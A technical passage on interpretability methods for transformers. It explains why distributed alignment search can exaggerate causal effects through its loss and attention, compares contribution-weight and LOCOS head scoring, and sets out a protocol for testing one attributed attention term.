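A term can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Removing A lowers the target's weight from 0.731 to 0.119, but if the target and its competitor have the same value vector, the head's output doesn't change. Published tests often cover only some of the claims, as the removals of ACC++ signals did.

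### When part of a state has more effect than the whole

In activation patching, researchers copy a state from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base) and measure how far the output moves towards the source's answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) copies only the part of the state that lies along certain directions. Researchers train these directions until the edited model gives the source's answer.

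In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz examine a puzzling result of this method: the trained part often changes the output more than the whole state does. Let $D$ be the difference between the source and base states, $r$ a trained direction of length 1, and $w$ the gradient of the output measure with respect to the state. For small changes, the two effects are

$$\text{whole state: } w\cdot D,\qquad \text{part along } r\text{: } (w\cdot r)(r\cdot D).$$

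If we split $D$ into perpendicular parts, their effects add up to that of the whole. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. The largest effect of any single direction is

$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot D+|w|\,|D|\big),$$

and it lies along the direction halfway between $w$ and $D$. For $D=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,1)$, copying the whole state has an effect of 1, while copying along the halfway direction has an effect of 1.207. That edit also moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the change of input leaves alone. With $w=(0,1)$, the whole state has no effect at all, but the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5.

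DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable. Training therefore pushes the direction towards the largest effect available, whether or not the model itself produces such an effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks, including subject-verb agreement, film sentiment, facts about cities and the names task, in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They measured effects in units of $T$, the change in output when the whole input changes from base to source. At the last position after the last layer, copying the whole state gives exactly $T$, because the output depends on nothing else. DAS trained with cross-entropy gave a median effect of 1.64 to 3.00 $T$ there, depending on the model. Its effect exceeded $T$ in 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations of model and task where some direction could exceed $T$. When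 they started from the same directions but trained with a squared-error loss aimed at $T$, the effect differed from $T$ by a median of 3%.

Only the loss differed between these runs, so it explains most of the excess. DAS also exceeded $T$ in all 84 cases on agreement pairs that changed only the noun's number. The excess therefore cannot be due only to the standard pairs changing the noun as well, which might pull the output back. DAS exceeded $T$ again in all 13 cases with new sentence templates for the two-name version of the names task. Testing on unseen prompts does not remove this kind of inflation, because the trained direction shifts the output in the same way on every prompt.

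Earlier in the network, other positions also carry information, so copying one state usually has a smaller effect than $T$. In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state copying at 18,221 sites, each a region of the sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, DAS moved the output although whole-state copying had no significant positive effect, even when combined with copying another region. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 $T$.

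### Raising attention to the edited position

Much of the excess inside the network came through attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later attention weights at their values from the base run, the total excess of DAS over whole-state copying fell by 58%, while whole-state copying kept 90% of its effect.

One example runs Qwen2.5-0.5B on a film review. The source is the same review with "sweet" and "cherished" replaced by "vile" and "hated", or the reverse. At the verb in layer 10, copying the whole state moved the output by about 0.1 $T$, while DAS moved it by 0.86 $T$. With attention held fixed, DAS moved it by only 0.09 $T$. The trained edit raised the last word's attention to the altered verb when the source was negative, but when the source was positive, the same direction lowered that attention and moved the output by only 0.03 $T$.

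A similar effect appears in Pythia-1b on sentences in which an opening "No" permits a later "any". In layers 6 to 8, DAS had effects of 1.1 to 1.4 $T$ at the opening word, while copying the whole state there had an effect of at most 0.06 $T$. Fixing the attention removed at least 97% of the DAS effect. The model has already moved the information elsewhere by these layers, but a reader who saw only a map of DAS effects would conclude that it still relies on the opening word.

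To see how an edit can attract attention, take a head that reads the edited position, and suppose its query and its other logits stay the same. Let $a$ be the attention weight on that position and $g$ the gradient of the attention logit with respect to the state there. Copying the whole state changes the logit by $g\cdot D$, while a single direction can change it by up to $\tfrac12(g\cdot D+|g||D|)$. If the logit changes by $\delta$, the new weight is

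$$a'=\frac{a\,e^{\delta}}{1-a+a\,e^{\delta}},$$

which is the same as adding $\delta$ to the weight's log-odds.

Suppose $a$ is 0.01, $g$ has length 3, $D$ has length 4, and the two are perpendicular. The difference between the inputs then has no effect on the head's logit, so copying the whole state leaves the weight at 0.01. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between $g$ and $D$ raises the logit by 6 and the weight to 0.80.

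This description is approximate because it leaves out most of the response of layer normalisation, so it holds only for changes that are small compared with the state. It also covers only the first layer that reads the edited position. Excluding the names task, the largest rise in attention was in that layer at 36% to 66% of the sites before the last position, depending on the model. At the other sites, as in the film review, it was in a later layer.

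### What this means for confirming an attribution

A credit can be inflated in the same way as an intervention. In the example above, splitting $D$ into the part along the halfway direction and the remainder gives two logit terms, +6 and −6. The attention weight is 0.01 for both inputs, so there is no shift to explain, yet the Shapley value credits the first part with +0.40 and the remainder with −0.40. Integrated gradients gives +0.06 and −0.06. Copying the first part alone raises the weight to 0.80. This agrees with its large Shapley credit but isn't independent confirmation, because the attribution and the intervention both use a direction chosen for its effect.

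The terms should therefore come from a procedure that does not optimize for the effect being tested. Singular vectors of the query-key matrix, features from a sparse autoencoder and differences between class averages all meet this condition. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, untrained differences between averages had effects close to those of copying the whole state, though this comparison left out the names task.

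The formula for the new weight also predicts the effect of removing a term. If a term adds $\delta$ to the target's logit and nothing to the others, removing it should lower the target's log-odds by $\delta$. Subtracting the term from the logits and recomputing the softmax must give this result, so that test only checks the arithmetic. The prediction can fail only in the running model, where removing the component's output also affects layer normalisation.

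The experiments in *Whose Effect Is It?* involve copying between inputs, so the percentages may not apply to removals or steering. Researchers also disagree about what the excess means. Makelov and colleagues called such effects an interpretability illusion in 2024, but Wu and colleagues replied that they can be evidence of latent causal structure. The disagreement matters less for an attribution, which is meant to explain a shift that occurred between two states of the model. An effect that appears only under a trained edit is not part of that shift.

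### From attention to output

Suppose that removing a term does change the attention weights, from $a_j$ to $a'_j$. With the values held fixed, the head's output changes by

$$\sum_j (a'_j-a_j)\,\tilde v_j,$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector of key $j$ after the head's output matrix. As before, this is zero if all the value vectors are the same. A head may also attend strongly to a position and write very little from it.

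Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how much each position supplies to the output $o$ of an attention layer:

$$c_j=a_j\,\frac{|\tilde v_j|}{|o|}\,\cos(\tilde v_j,o).$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the relative length of the value vector, and how well its direction matches that of the output. The contributions sum to 1 over all heads and positions, and a negative contribution opposes the output. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token received 71% of the attention on average but contributed only 14% of the output. The table gives the same figures for the 3B model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. For the 1B model, the figures are 63% and 24%.

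To compare contribution weights with attention, Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens by each, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. On maths problems, contribution weights identified both important and dispensable tokens better than attention did in all four models. Results on web text were similar, with a partial exception in DeepSeek-7B. They excluded attention sinks from the main test because deleting them does disproportionate damage. When they included the sinks, the attention ranking placed them near the top, and the models' performance collapsed immediately.

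A token can matter even if its contribution is small. Shrinking the first token's value vector towards zero in LLaMA-3.1-8B made predictions steadily worse. That vector points partly against the other tokens' values, with an average cosine of about −0.2, so it cancels some of their contribution to the head's output. Suppose the other values all equal 1 and the first token's value is −0.2. The output is then $1-1.2a$, where $a$ is the attention on the first token. Raising $a$ from 0.6 to 0.83 shrinks the output from 0.28 to almost zero, and raising it further to 1 changes the output to −0.2. The size of an attention shift is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless one also knows the values.

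These tests show which tokens matter, but they do not isolate the effect of a change in attention, since they edit the values. The measure also compares each value with the layer's own output, which may have little to do with the answer. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, address both points. Their method, LOCOS, scores what a head writes towards the correct answer:

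$$\varphi_j=a_j\,(u_y\cdot\tilde v_j),$$

where $u_y$ is the vector that the model uses to compute the output logit of the answer token $y$. They apply it to long texts that contain one relevant fact, with questions that share few or no words with that fact. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write towards the answer "Yuki". Its score is the sum of $\varphi_j$ over the positions of the fact, minus the average for a stretch of other text of the same length. In an illustration with invented numbers, a head with an attention weight of 0.30 adds almost nothing to the answer's logit, while one with a weight of 0.08 adds 1.3.

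To test the scores, Gema and colleagues replaced the queries of the top-ranked heads with each head's average query and left the value and output matrices unchanged. This changes attention directly, so it is close to the experiment needed to test the claim about output. But it doesn't isolate a single shift, because the edit applies at every token position and changes the inputs to later heads. The keys also still differ, so a head can still attend to some tokens more than others in a pattern that doesn't depend on the current token. The exact edit is not entirely clear, because an appendix on the software describes setting the queries to zero instead, which would make attention uniform.

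| Heads edited in Qwen3-8B | Overlap with the correct answer (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 5 by LOCOS | 0.321 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by the same score with attention only | 0.148 |
| Top 50 by literal copying | 0.292 |
| Random heads, up to 50 | 0.358 to 0.402 |

The attention-only version is the most informative comparison because it differs from LOCOS only in ignoring what the head writes. Editing the heads LOCOS chose did more damage in three of the six models, and the two methods did about equally well in two others. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version did better, with an overlap of 0.118 after edits to 20 heads, against 0.369 for LOCOS. Scoring what a head writes made the selection more reliable across models, though not better in every one.

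The test may be circular, since LOCOS selects heads that write towards the answer and removing them must lower the answer's logit. Gema and colleagues therefore also edited the 50 heads with the most negative scores, and performance stayed near the baseline. They describe these heads as making equally large contributions from text outside the relevant fact. But the scores have a long tail only on the positive side, so the two groups' contributions may differ in size. Performance on arithmetic and on recall of memorised facts also stayed near the baseline when the top heads were edited, which is stronger evidence that those heads do something specific.

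The results apply to groups of heads. In Qwen3-8B, only two of the top ten heads by LOCOS were also among the top ten by activation patching, and in Gemma-3-12B only three were. A high score does not establish that one head matters on its own, and it is even weaker evidence that a single logit term within that head matters.

For a single term, multiplying each change in attention weight by $u_y\cdot\tilde v_j$ combines the two steps. If the target's value adds 1.0 to the answer's logit per unit of attention and the competitor's adds 0.9, removing A in the worked example lowers that logit by 0.06. If the competitor's value adds nothing, the drop is 0.61. These figures cover only the direct effect, and the analyst still has to run the rest of the model because later heads may use the head's output or compensate for its loss.

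### A test protocol for one attributed term

One claim to test is that the order term in Lee and colleagues' prompts about nine lettered boxes carries the object's place in the list and helps the head attend to the right box. Before running anything, the analyst should fix the baseline, the list of terms and the division rule, and write down the expected changes in attention and output.

1. **Removal.** Subtract the order term from the head's logits, recompute the softmax and run the rest of the model. Record the attention weight on the right box and the output logit of its letter relative to the other letters. Then remove the same part of the head's input in the running model, with layer normalisation recomputed. A large difference between the two attention weights means that the fixed-scale calculation describes the model poorly. If the removal has little effect, the lexical term may be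 enough without it, so the analyst should also try adding the order term alone to the baseline.

2. **Replacement from another prompt.** Keep the list the same, but take the order term from a prompt that asks for the object in seventh place instead of third. If the term carries order, attention should move towards the seventh box, which is a stricter requirement than merely leaving the third. The term should keep the size it had in the second prompt, without any training. For comparison, copy the head's whole row of logits, which reproduces the full attention shift. If the order term alone has a larger effect, the other terms must oppose it, and the analyst should report them too.

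3. **Matched random control.** Repeat the replacement with random subspaces of the query that have the same number of dimensions, scaled so that each edit is as long as the real one. If the real effect is larger than those of 99 random edits, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 100. That holds only if the analyst chose the term in advance. If it was the strongest of 1,000 candidates, each control should be the strongest of 1,000 random ones. For the output, a useful further control moves the same amount of attention to a randomly chosen box. If the answer follows the attention there, the model is using the position to which the head attends. If the answer merely gets worse, the edit may have disrupted the head in some other way.

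4. **Prediction on unseen prompts.** Use the earlier prompts to estimate how much the order term changes each box's logit, then predict the attention weights for new objects, letters and list lengths. Calculating the prediction from the new prompts' own logits would only repeat the arithmetic. Some prompts should be cases where nothing ought to happen, such as a swap between two lists in which the requested objects differ but have the same place. Shuffling the letters separates an object's place from the name of its box. Lists with more than nine objects are also worth testing, since a description can fail outside the range that suggested it, as it did for the head that attended to the "1" in years only up to 1986.
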